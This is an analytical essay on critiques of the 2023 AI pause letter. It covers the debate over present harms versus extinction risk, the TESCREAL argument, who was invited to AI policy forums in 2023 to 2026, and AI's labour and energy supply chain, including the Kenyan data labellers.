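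Another researcher on the list, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, also objected, but on different grounds. Her paper had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She therefore accepted that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe but rejected the letter's account of how it would happen.

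### The statement, point by point

Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks and records of where media come from, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. They also agreed that it was "indeed time to act". But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful proposals, and singled out the letter's phrases "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence".

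They used "hype" to mean describing a program as a mind, which they argued persuades people that there is a sentient being behind the text. In the passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they wrote that people then trust what ChatGPT tells them when they shouldn't, and blame the program for what its makers have done. Accountability, they wrote, lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". This applies their 2021 argument about readers and meaning to politics.

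The reply lists three present dangers, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces: exploited workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies, a flood of synthetic media that repeats old prejudices and damages public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Each is a harm that some people do to others. The regulation the reply asks for matches these dangers. Transparency would show what a company had built and from what, accountability would hold the company responsible for the consequences, and labour protection would cover those who do the work.

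They also rejected the letter's talk of giving society time to "adapt" and of coping with disruptions "that AI will cause", which they read as treating the future as settled. They argued that the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people could decide differently.

They were right about the grammar, since the phrase "AI will cause" leaves out the people responsible for the disruptions. They were less fair to the letter as a whole. Its call for a six-month pause assumes that people can choose to stop, and the institute gave examples of technologies that societies had halted. The letter's plea that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is also close to the position in their own statement.

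The statement comes closest to the AI Now Institute in its third item, concentrated power, but its argument doesn't depend on market structure. If regulators split the industry into a hundred equal-sized companies, most of AI Now's complaint would lapse. Gebru and her co-authors' complaint would remain, because a hundred small companies can copy artists' work and underpay the people who label data, in Kenya or elsewhere, as easily as three large ones. A monopoly that documented its data, paid its workers properly and accepted liability would meet most of the statement's demands but hardly any of AI Now's.

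Their argument depends on a view about whose injuries count. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru later signed a letter with other researchers and campaigners, described in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. They said that technology executives and their publicists had long defined which dangers the news media covered. The signatories' communities had experienced AI as a means of discrimination, harassment or surveillance.

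### Did the letter ignore present harms?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read the letter much as Mitchell did. According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), they argued that it focused on speculative threats and proposed nothing to address the harms of existing AI, such as careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data.

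The institute denied this. Its FAQ, published on the same day as the statement, called a list of present harms "deeply concerning" and said it was possible to work on both these and future dangers. It also cited the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act and for the Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. But an organisation can care about a problem and still leave it out of a letter, so the letter's text is a better test of the criticism than these statements.

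| Harm raised in the 2021 paper or the statement | The letter | The FAQ, 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media and false information | Asks about "propaganda and untruth"; proposes watermarks | Listed |
| Exploited workers | Asks only about lost jobs | "Adverse impact on labor" |
| Data taken without permission | Absent | Absent |
| Concentrated power | Objects to "unelected tech leaders" deciding | Listed |
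| Discrimination and bias | Absent | Listed |
| Environmental damage | Absent | Listed |

Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the pause, which would have left every existing product on sale, but wrong about the letter as a whole, because the liability, auditing and watermarks it also called for would apply to systems already in use. Liability is what people injured by a product most need.

The letter named present dangers that could affect anyone, such as propaganda and unemployment, but left out those that fall mainly on particular groups, such as the discrimination documented in the 2021 paper it cited. The institute named discrimination only in the FAQ, after the criticism had begun. It is therefore too strong to say that the letter ignored present harms, but the charge that it put some people's injuries before others' is well supported.

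The institute's FAQ cited a news report of a person who had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. To persuade readers who thought AGI was hype, the institute offered the death as evidence that AI systems were growing "ever more powerful" with no known upper limit. The account Bender and colleagues had given two years earlier could explain the same death without a powerful system. It requires only a fluent program, a reader who mistakes it for a person, and a company selling it, which makes it clearer whom a family could sue.

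Some people worked on both sides of the debate. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the letter, and in the same week his organisation asked the Federal Trade Commission to use existing consumer protection law to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT. The philosopher Seth Lazar, another early signatory, also signed a statement on AI harms from the research community around FAccT, the conference at which the Stochastic Parrots paper had appeared. Signing the letter didn't stop either of them from addressing other harms, though two cases can't settle whether alarm about extinction draws attention away from those harms across a whole country.

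### Longtermism and the TESCREAL argument

Gebru and her co-authors also attacked the institute's philosophy, calling the institute a "longtermist" organisation aligned with a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, mainly because far more people could live then than are alive today. Its critics fear that if those trillions count equally, their interests will always outweigh the suffering of people alive now.

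The letter gives this charge little support. One of its four questions was whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the institute clearly expected readers to answer no. A footnote lists eugenics and altering inheritable human genes among the technologies society had rightly put on hold. People promoting a race of enhanced posthumans would be unlikely to write either passage. But Gebru and her co-authors were describing the institute, and its donors and founders may well have held views that its staff kept out of the letter.

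Worry about extinction doesn't require longtermism either. About eight billion people are alive, so if AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all of them, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Longtermism matters when the estimated chance is tiny. At one in a billion, the expected loss among the living is eight people, and extinction could be the world's first concern only if we also counted a vast number of possible future people. The charge of longtermism therefore has force against someone who concedes that extinction is extremely improbable and still ranks it first, but very little against someone who thinks it likely.

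Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, made a different, historical argument about longtermism. Torres told Popular Science (*There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*) that longtermists had promoted AGI as a "messianic thing that's going to save humanity", that billionaires had believed them and paid for it, and that the same people were now alarmed at the speed of the result. This argument could be true whatever the odds of extinction.

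Gebru and Torres developed the theory of the "TESCREAL bundle", which they set out at length in a 2024 paper and discussed together at Truthdig's live event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, adherents of the first four hope that people or their successors will surpass human limits through technology. Rationalism here means an internet-based movement for clearer reasoning whose members have long worried about AI, and effective altruism is a movement to do the most good per dollar or hour. Gebru and Torres argued that these overlapping movements made AGI seem an obvious goal and inherited from twentieth-century eugenics a habit of ranking people by intelligence.

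The paper also makes an engineering argument close to Heidy Khlaaf's. A system meant to do everything has no specification to test it against, unlike a system with a defined purpose. Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should build tools for particular tasks and abandon AGI. This argument does not depend on the paper's history of cosmism and related ideas, and many signatories of the pause letter could accept it.

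The bundle itself is easier to dispute. Some members of the seven movements want to reach AGI as fast as possible, while others want governments to forbid it. If the same beliefs explain both positions, it is hard to predict from them which one a person will take. An idea's origins are also weak evidence about whether it is true. Eugenicists founded much of statistics, for example, and epidemiologists rely on it every day. The theory explains money and recruitment better than it answers the argument that AI is dangerous.

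Others have criticised longtermism without adopting the whole bundle. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, calls it the main ideological tool large AI companies use to launder their reputations, because it lets them present building AGI as philanthropy. She thinks effective altruism teaches rich people to seek measurable results within the existing order and never to ask how the distribution of wealth came about. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but finds weaknesses in both schools when people apply them to politics, so rejecting longtermism does not settle how seriously to take the long term.

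### From the 2023 statement to Gebru's 2026 interviews

Bender developed the argument about hype with the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, they wrote that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination, rather than an imagined power to wipe out humanity. According to Voices of VR's summary of their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they group people who promote AI with people who fear it, because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable.

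The AI Now Institute takes the same view of AGI, and that view has the same weakness. People who campaign to stop a technology don't think it is inevitable. Both camps believe that AI is or will soon be very capable, but they can agree on that and still want opposite things done about it.

Bender (2026) has since observed that "artificial intelligence" covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text, and that the term still has no precise definition. If so, it is unclear what "the risk from AI" refers to, and a regulator would do better to ask which system someone had built and whom they were using it on. People who fear extinction can meet this objection by saying which systems they mean. The pause letter did so crudely, by specifying systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mitchell complained that nobody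 could tell which systems those were, and the institute answered in its FAQ that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy.

On 30 September 2026, the Swedish foundation behind the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", named Gebru among its laureates. Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported that the year's prizes went to two women and two women-led organisations. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) listed "unchecked AI development" alongside authoritarian rule and patriarchal violence as entrenched forms of power. An earlier laureate, the Filipino activist Nicanor Perlas, took the other side of the dispute by signing the pause letter.

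The following day, Gebru said in an interview that claims of existential risk were overblown. She accused executives of wanting to police themselves, and Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) identifies them as Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

Gebru's opponents had changed since 2023. The statement she wrote with Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell answered a nonprofit that wanted companies to stop work and submit to outside auditors and new regulators, so accusing it of self-policing would have made no sense. The accusation makes much more sense against executives who had just signed voluntary standards at the White House. It is also more reasonable to suspect people's motives when they sell the product they are warning about.

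Her description of the products has not changed, and this part of her argument is weaker than it was. She still contrasts "faulty, unreliable systems" with the superintelligence that the companies advertise, as though evidence that current systems are unreliable were evidence against superintelligence. In 2023 the institute said that AI could already compete with people at a wide variety of tasks, and that judgement has held up better than the statement's description of such abilities as imagined. A system can be very capable and still fail unpredictably, and that combination is much of what frightens people who worry about losing control of AI. The principle that builders must answer for what they build also applies to such a system, where more is at stake.

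## Objections to AI policy forums built around chief executives

Since 2023, critics have objected to who is invited to AI policy meetings. They argue that attendees decide which risks count, and that the people a government consults will describe the dangers they know about but are unlikely to dwell on the ones they cause. Company heads have a fair claim to technical authority because they know what their systems can do. A government that consults them first also gives them moral authority, because it treats them as the people who should say how much danger is acceptable. A nurse or warehouse worker who comes to a later meeting then has to argue against an existing agenda.

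Three events of 2023 left enough of a record to check parts of this complaint.

### The White House, May 2023

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) listed no other participants, so unions, universities and civil-rights groups were not represented.

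The officials raised civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values as well as safety and security. They told the four men that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. They also stressed "the importance of their leadership" and asked them to model responsible behaviour, which is close to what critics mean by moral authority. But the White House's account does not mention extinction. The pause letter had already put the subject in the news, but the White House may have invited these executives simply because they ran the leading companies.

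The White House anticipated the objection by describing the meeting as part of a wider effort that included civil-rights organisations, researchers and communities. It pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from automated systems. The meeting produced only a promise from the executives to keep talking. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July and eight more in September, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The commitments, which included testing systems before release and telling users when AI had generated content, were useful but unenforceable.

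### Senator Schumer's first forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of nine "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September 2023. He invited all 100 senators and excluded the press and the public. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, a page from a trade association for consumer-data companies, lists the 22 guests. Twelve were current or former leaders of technology companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Two ran trade associations, three led unions and two led civil-rights groups. The other three were researchers or heads of technology nonprofits. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* puts the number of technology chief executives at 13. By either count, technology companies had more than half the seats.

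Senators from both parties objected. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). He questioned why Congress would ask monopolists for advice and then do so behind closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the companies would be lobbying Congress "without anybody to push back against them" (Seddiq, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). Seddiq also quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute on widespread doubts about whether the guests represented the public's concerns. Clément Delangue, a guest who runs the AI company Hugging Face, conceded that the list might not be the most representative.

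Warren was wrong that nobody would push back. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, planned to tell the senators that workers were tired of being "guinea pigs". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the chance to present the views of people affected by AI. But they were outnumbered, and each guest had three minutes for opening remarks.

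Schumer argued that AI is technically complicated and keeps changing, so senators needed realistic direction from executives who understood it. His co-host Todd Young said in a statement to VentureBeat (*Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*) that the ordinary committees would stay in charge of any legislation. Senators do need answers from developers, but the forum was a poor way to get them because the more than 65 senators who came could not ask questions. A day earlier, a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had questioned industry figures and other experts at a hearing that has a full public transcript.

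Accounts of the first forum only partly support the claim that executives' presence steers discussion toward the risks they prefer. According to a person in the room, Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, Zuckerberg talked about open models, and IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licensing that other companies wanted. Miller lists the subjects as deepfakes in elections, high-risk uses of AI, jobs, national security and privacy, most of which are present harms. But the list omits market power, the subject that executives whom Hawley called monopolists had most reason to avoid. Because the forum was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether someone raised it without success.

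### The eight forums that followed

The hosts' best reply is that they went on to hear from more guests, 165 in all by December. Lazzaro (2023) concluded in *2023's most pleasant surprise* that an event many people had dismissed as a photo opportunity had grown to include diverse and informed voices. She quoted Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, who thought privacy had helped by keeping senators from performing for the cameras.

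Some of the new guests were prominent critics. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, attended the second forum. Arvind Narayanan attended the fourth and argued there that some AI products, such as software that screens job candidates by video, don't work for anyone. He wanted Congress to consider minimum performance standards for AI used in important decisions. By then, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots reply, was asking for rules that protected people and not only corporations. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, welcomed the change but noted that the unbalanced first session had probably been the most visible.

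Unions were less well represented than the hosts implied in their reply. Miller counted 13 union guests among the 127 people at the first seven forums. Three of them were among the 22 guests at the first forum, the one critics attacked. Unions therefore had 14 per cent of the seats at that forum and about 10 per cent over the next six.

The eighth session, on 6 December, was devoted to extinction. Schumer began by giving each of 17 guests thirty seconds to state their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a signatory of the pause letter, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and Russell had a side in the argument. If he was right, the industry guests made extinction seem less likely at that session, the opposite of what critics of the framing would expect.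 The guests also discussed whether alarm about AI was a route to regulatory capture, and several told Miller that the group had quickly rejected the idea.

The complaint about guest lists fits the ninth forum best. Its subject was national security, and its 21 guests included the heads of the defence-technology companies Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, but only one union leader and two civil-liberties advocates. Schumer presented the subject as competition with China and gave the first questions to Schmidt, who asked for more government money to speed up AI development. Miller reports little discussion of whether the government should spend more on military AI, or of the dangers of doing so. Matthew Biggs, the union leader, had to remind the others that they were talking about billions of dollars of taxpayers' money. The presence of so many company representatives does seem to have narrowed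 this debate, although fear of extinction played no part in that.

The senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. According to Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024), it stressed the need for data-privacy protections, which critics at the fourth forum had asked for, and for Defense Department access to AI, which suited the companies at the ninth forum. The roadmap was advice to committees and did not make either measure law.

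### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain's AI Safety Summit was deliberately small. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main planners, said attendance would be limited to about 100 people, roughly split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials promised chances for an inclusive debate beforehand but reserved the summit itself for those who had "already done thinking" about frontier AI.

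On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. The TUC, a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute. They objected mainly that the summit dwelt on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They described people being fired by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police relying on discredited predictions of crime.

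Amnesty International UK pointed to Sunak's praise, a week earlier, for AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. Amnesty's Damini Satija said he had ignored research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them. The government hosting a summit on AI's dangers was therefore promoting one of the uses that worried the critics.

The guest list supports only some of the letter's claims. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The list included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but no trade unions.

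| Event in 2023 | Companies, investors and trade bodies | Unions | Researchers, nonprofits and other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, May | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First Senate forum, September | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Bletchley Park, November | 40 | 0 | 46 |
| Eighth Senate forum, December | 7 | 1 | 9 |

*The Bletchley row counts organisations and the others count people. Government officials and multilateral bodies are left out.*

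By these numbers, companies did not dominate Bletchley. That charge fits the White House meeting and the first Senate forum much better. But the 46 included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, which all work on catastrophic risk. The equal number of seats did not guarantee a fair hearing for people worried about being fired by an algorithm, and unions, which would have pressed that case hardest, had no seats.

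Judging by the Bletchley summit, the complaint may also reverse cause and effect. The British government first decided that the summit would be about frontier AI and then invited people who had thought about it, so the choice of risk shaped the guest list as much as the reverse. Inviting a few union representatives would have changed little unless the government had also broadened the subject.

Twenty-eight governments signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government described to Parliament as a shared understanding of the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. The letter's signatories didn't get the equal seat they had requested for the communities most exposed to harm. They had also argued to Sunak that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and many people who fear extinction could agree with that.

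### The later summits

Ginis made the opposite complaint about the Paris summit of February 2025, objecting that hardly anyone there was focused on AI's dangers, among which he included mass unemployment and disinformation as well as loss of control. Delegates talked instead about who would own AI and who would stay ahead. He wrote that companies had become national assets, which led to less transparency, weaker regulation and more backroom deals.

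Extinction had slipped down the agenda in Paris, yet on Ginis's account the companies came out stronger. That is awkward for the view that talk of extinction is what keeps corporate power safe from challenge. The same pattern appeared in Washington that year, when the Trump administration published an AI plan built on deregulation. More than 90 organisations had launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before. In AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*, Amba Kak and Myers West said that Big Tech interests had written the official plan to advance AI "that's used on us, not by us". Companies can evidently win favour by promising growth and victory over China as well as by warning of disaster.

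The next summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. AI Now Institute's *Research* page lists a publication called "Reframing Impact", dated a month earlier. The title reuses the word "impact" from the summit's name, much as critics of Bletchley had contested the meaning of "safety".

The AI Now Institute says its staff spoke at the UN General Assembly and before the Senate Banking Committee and a House subcommittee on protecting workers in 2025 and 2026. The institute can no longer fairly say that governments refuse to listen to it, though a witness at a committee hearing gets far less attention than Musk arriving at the Capitol.

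New York City tried a public version of the executives' forum on 5 October 2026. After the September warnings about extinction, the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, called a rare hearing before the whole council and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the Tech Action Working Group of the Democratic Socialists of America objected that she was focusing attention on the executives' views about how to regulate their own technology. The group wanted the council to hear about facial recognition, electricity bills and software that sets prices from people's personal data.

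Yet the companies did not seem to want the attention. According to the organisers' own account in New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026), only Meta agreed to send a representative without the threat of a subpoena. Aashna Agarwal of the AI Now Institute testified to the same committee. An invitation to a private meeting with senators may well be an honour that adds to an executive's authority, but public questioning under threat of subpoena is closer to what Warren and Hawley had asked for. The critics' objection is much weaker when it does not distinguish between the two.

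### Forums without the executives

Some people have stopped seeking a larger role in these forums and organised their own meetings. In January 2026, about 90 union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics and progressive organisers met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of people prominent in the AI debate. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The group represented a much wider range of American life than Schumer's first forum, but the meeting was just as closed.

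The People's AI Assembly, which the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union held in New York on 19 October 2026, was open to anyone who registered. Press coverage collected by AI Now describes a crowd that spilled onto the balconies, laughed at Mayor Zohran Mamdani's jokes and cheered Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission. The writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein also spoke. Mamdani said that the federal government had abdicated on AI, that the technology's rapid spread was not inevitable, and that public officials should hold the companies to account. Coda Story used its headline to ask who will get to define the danger.

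At the Assembly, the answer was the hosts and the speakers they had chosen. It was a successful political rally, attended by people who were already interested. It showed that criticism of AI companies could fill a hall and win a mayor's support, but not what New Yorkers in general would decide about AI after hearing several sides.

In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) observes that demand for AI regulation has surged but that polls only broadly indicate which rules people would support. A citizens' assembly is meant to find that out. Organisers usually pick its members by lot, so that they resemble the population, and give them time to question experts and deliberate.

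Tang also wrote the most ambitious proposal of this kind, with the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), published on 23 September, calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Unlike Gebru, Landemore and Tang accept that frontier AI is dangerous. They take Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slower pace seriously, but think chief executives can't achieve this alone.

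Landemore and Tang use game theory to explain why companies race each other, as do the United States and China. Companies use the race between the countries to excuse their own. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose that developing AI safely and more slowly is worth 3 to each of two companies if both do it, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and holding back while the rival races is worth nothing. Both companies would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two in three.

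Landemore and Tang argue that the remedy for mistrust is assurance, which requires verification and a witness every side believes. Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply limits the companies set, won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Heidy Khlaaf makes much the same complaint about AI developers. An assembly would address it by letting the public decide how much risk to accept.

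The stag hunt comparison holds only if everyone involved prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. A government that thinks the danger is small may prefer the lead, and then no witness, however credible, will persuade it to hold back. The assembly would also need someone to explain frontier AI to members who had never worked on it. If its organisers called Altman first and a union last, the dispute over Schumer's guest list would recur.

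## Accounts of AI as extraction of minerals, energy, labour and data

Since at least 2018, several writers have criticised the AI industry by describing AI as extractivism, meaning the taking of minerals, energy, water, labour and data from places and people with little say in the matter. Their criticism rests on evidence that doesn't depend on forecasts, such as where an AI system's copper, electricity and training text came from.

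These writers mostly respond to the extinction story by describing AI's existing supply chain instead of debating an imagined future machine. They follow the chain from the mine to the data centre, the office where people label data, the user and often the dump. On this account, a miner, a data labeller or someone living beside a data centre is also an expert on AI, though governments invited few such people to the forums of 2023.

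### From a smart speaker to an empire

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) maps the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, published the map with SHARE Lab, Joler's research group. *Mining More Than Data* (Parsons, 2021) follows the device from mining to disposal. Workers mine and smelt the materials, then assemble, pack and ship the parts. In the home, the Echo collects data that Amazon can use to train AI, and when the owner throws it out, it may end up on a dump in Ghana or Pakistan.

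The map makes it hard to think of AI as software with no physical basis, but it doesn't show whether AI's share of the world's lithium or electricity is large or trivial. Later writers who tried to give figures have sometimes been badly wrong.

Two books published in 2019 deal with labour and data. In *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling pictures, that customers assume a computer has done. In *The Costs of Connection*, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that companies now treat daily life as a free raw material, much as colonial powers treated land, and called this data colonialism. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) covers minerals, labour and data together. It also discusses the state, including its police and armed forces, as a customer, which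 the map of a household gadget had left out.

The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) traced the supply chain for computing power. Later accounts focus more on workplaces. In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant call AI an "extraction machine" and describe it through the people who keep it running, including an annotator and a data-centre technician. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR supports, data workers research and publish accounts of their own workplaces.

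The journalist Karen Hao brought these arguments to a mass readership in *Empire of AI* (2025) by tying them to one company, OpenAI. The climate news outlet Drilled summarises her thesis as a claim that Sam Altman and his peers seek imperial as well as corporate power, and that they build their empires as others did, by extracting labour, energy, minerals, land and water. Hao's version of the argument is the most ambitious and, because she gives numbers, the easiest to test.

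### The Kenyan contractors who labelled text for OpenAI

About three dozen people in Kenya read descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that ChatGPT would be less likely to produce such text. The *TIME* article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes their work, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four workers.

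OpenAI needed people to label harmful text because of how it had built GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor. It had trained that model on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model learned to reproduce the violent and racist language in them. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean so much text by hand, so OpenAI built a second program to detect such material. A program like this learns to recognise, say, sexual violence from passages that people have already marked as examples of it. It can then block similar passages before they reach the user or remove them from the training data of later models.

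From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" business. The most junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus roughly $70 because the material was so explicit. Sama disputes much of what its workers told Perrigo:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
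|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. By its own figures, the lowest-paid workers took home less than $1.50 an hour, below the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. All four workers said the work had scarred them, and one man told Perrigo he had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

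OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover supervisors, premises and other costs. OpenAI confirmed that the work went into ChatGPT's filter but said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty. The contracts were worth about $200,000, according to the documents. That would buy about 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour, so paying every worker $2 more an hour would have cost about $32,000. OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the story appeared and could have afforded higher wages.

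The workers had little bargaining power. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three-quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where half the people had no job. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, some of them illegal to possess in the United States. Sama says the illegal categories came in later instructions, while OpenAI says it never wanted them and blames a miscommunication. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers told the labellers that the company didn't want to expose them to such content again. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one labeller recalled answering. Most moved to work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

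So the workers these writers describe as exploited had wanted to keep the work, presumably on better terms. That is a reason for wage floors, real counselling and a right to refuse particular tasks, and against simply shaming a company into leaving.

Perrigo had earlier reported on Sama employees who reviewed violent posts for Facebook, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, that report led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote by the affected workers to form a union. These workers had much the same grievance against Sama as the employees who had labelled text for an AI company.

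### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on electricity. Its *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that this use grew by 17 per cent in 2025 and projects that it will roughly double by 2030. For comparison, Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports world totals from another IEA forecast.

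| | Data centres (TWh) | World (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | 28,200 | 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 | 33,600 | 2.8% |

These are small shares, and AI accounts for only part of them, since data centres also run email, video and online banking. On these projections, data centres cause about 9 per cent of the growth in the world's electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and the rest comes from uses such as industry, transport and air conditioning. The IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or roughly 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions.

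AI's part, however, is growing much faster than the rest. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025 and should triple by 2030. Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 1 per cent of the electricity data centres use today. The total is rising because more people use AI, and because they use it for video generation, long reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short written answer.

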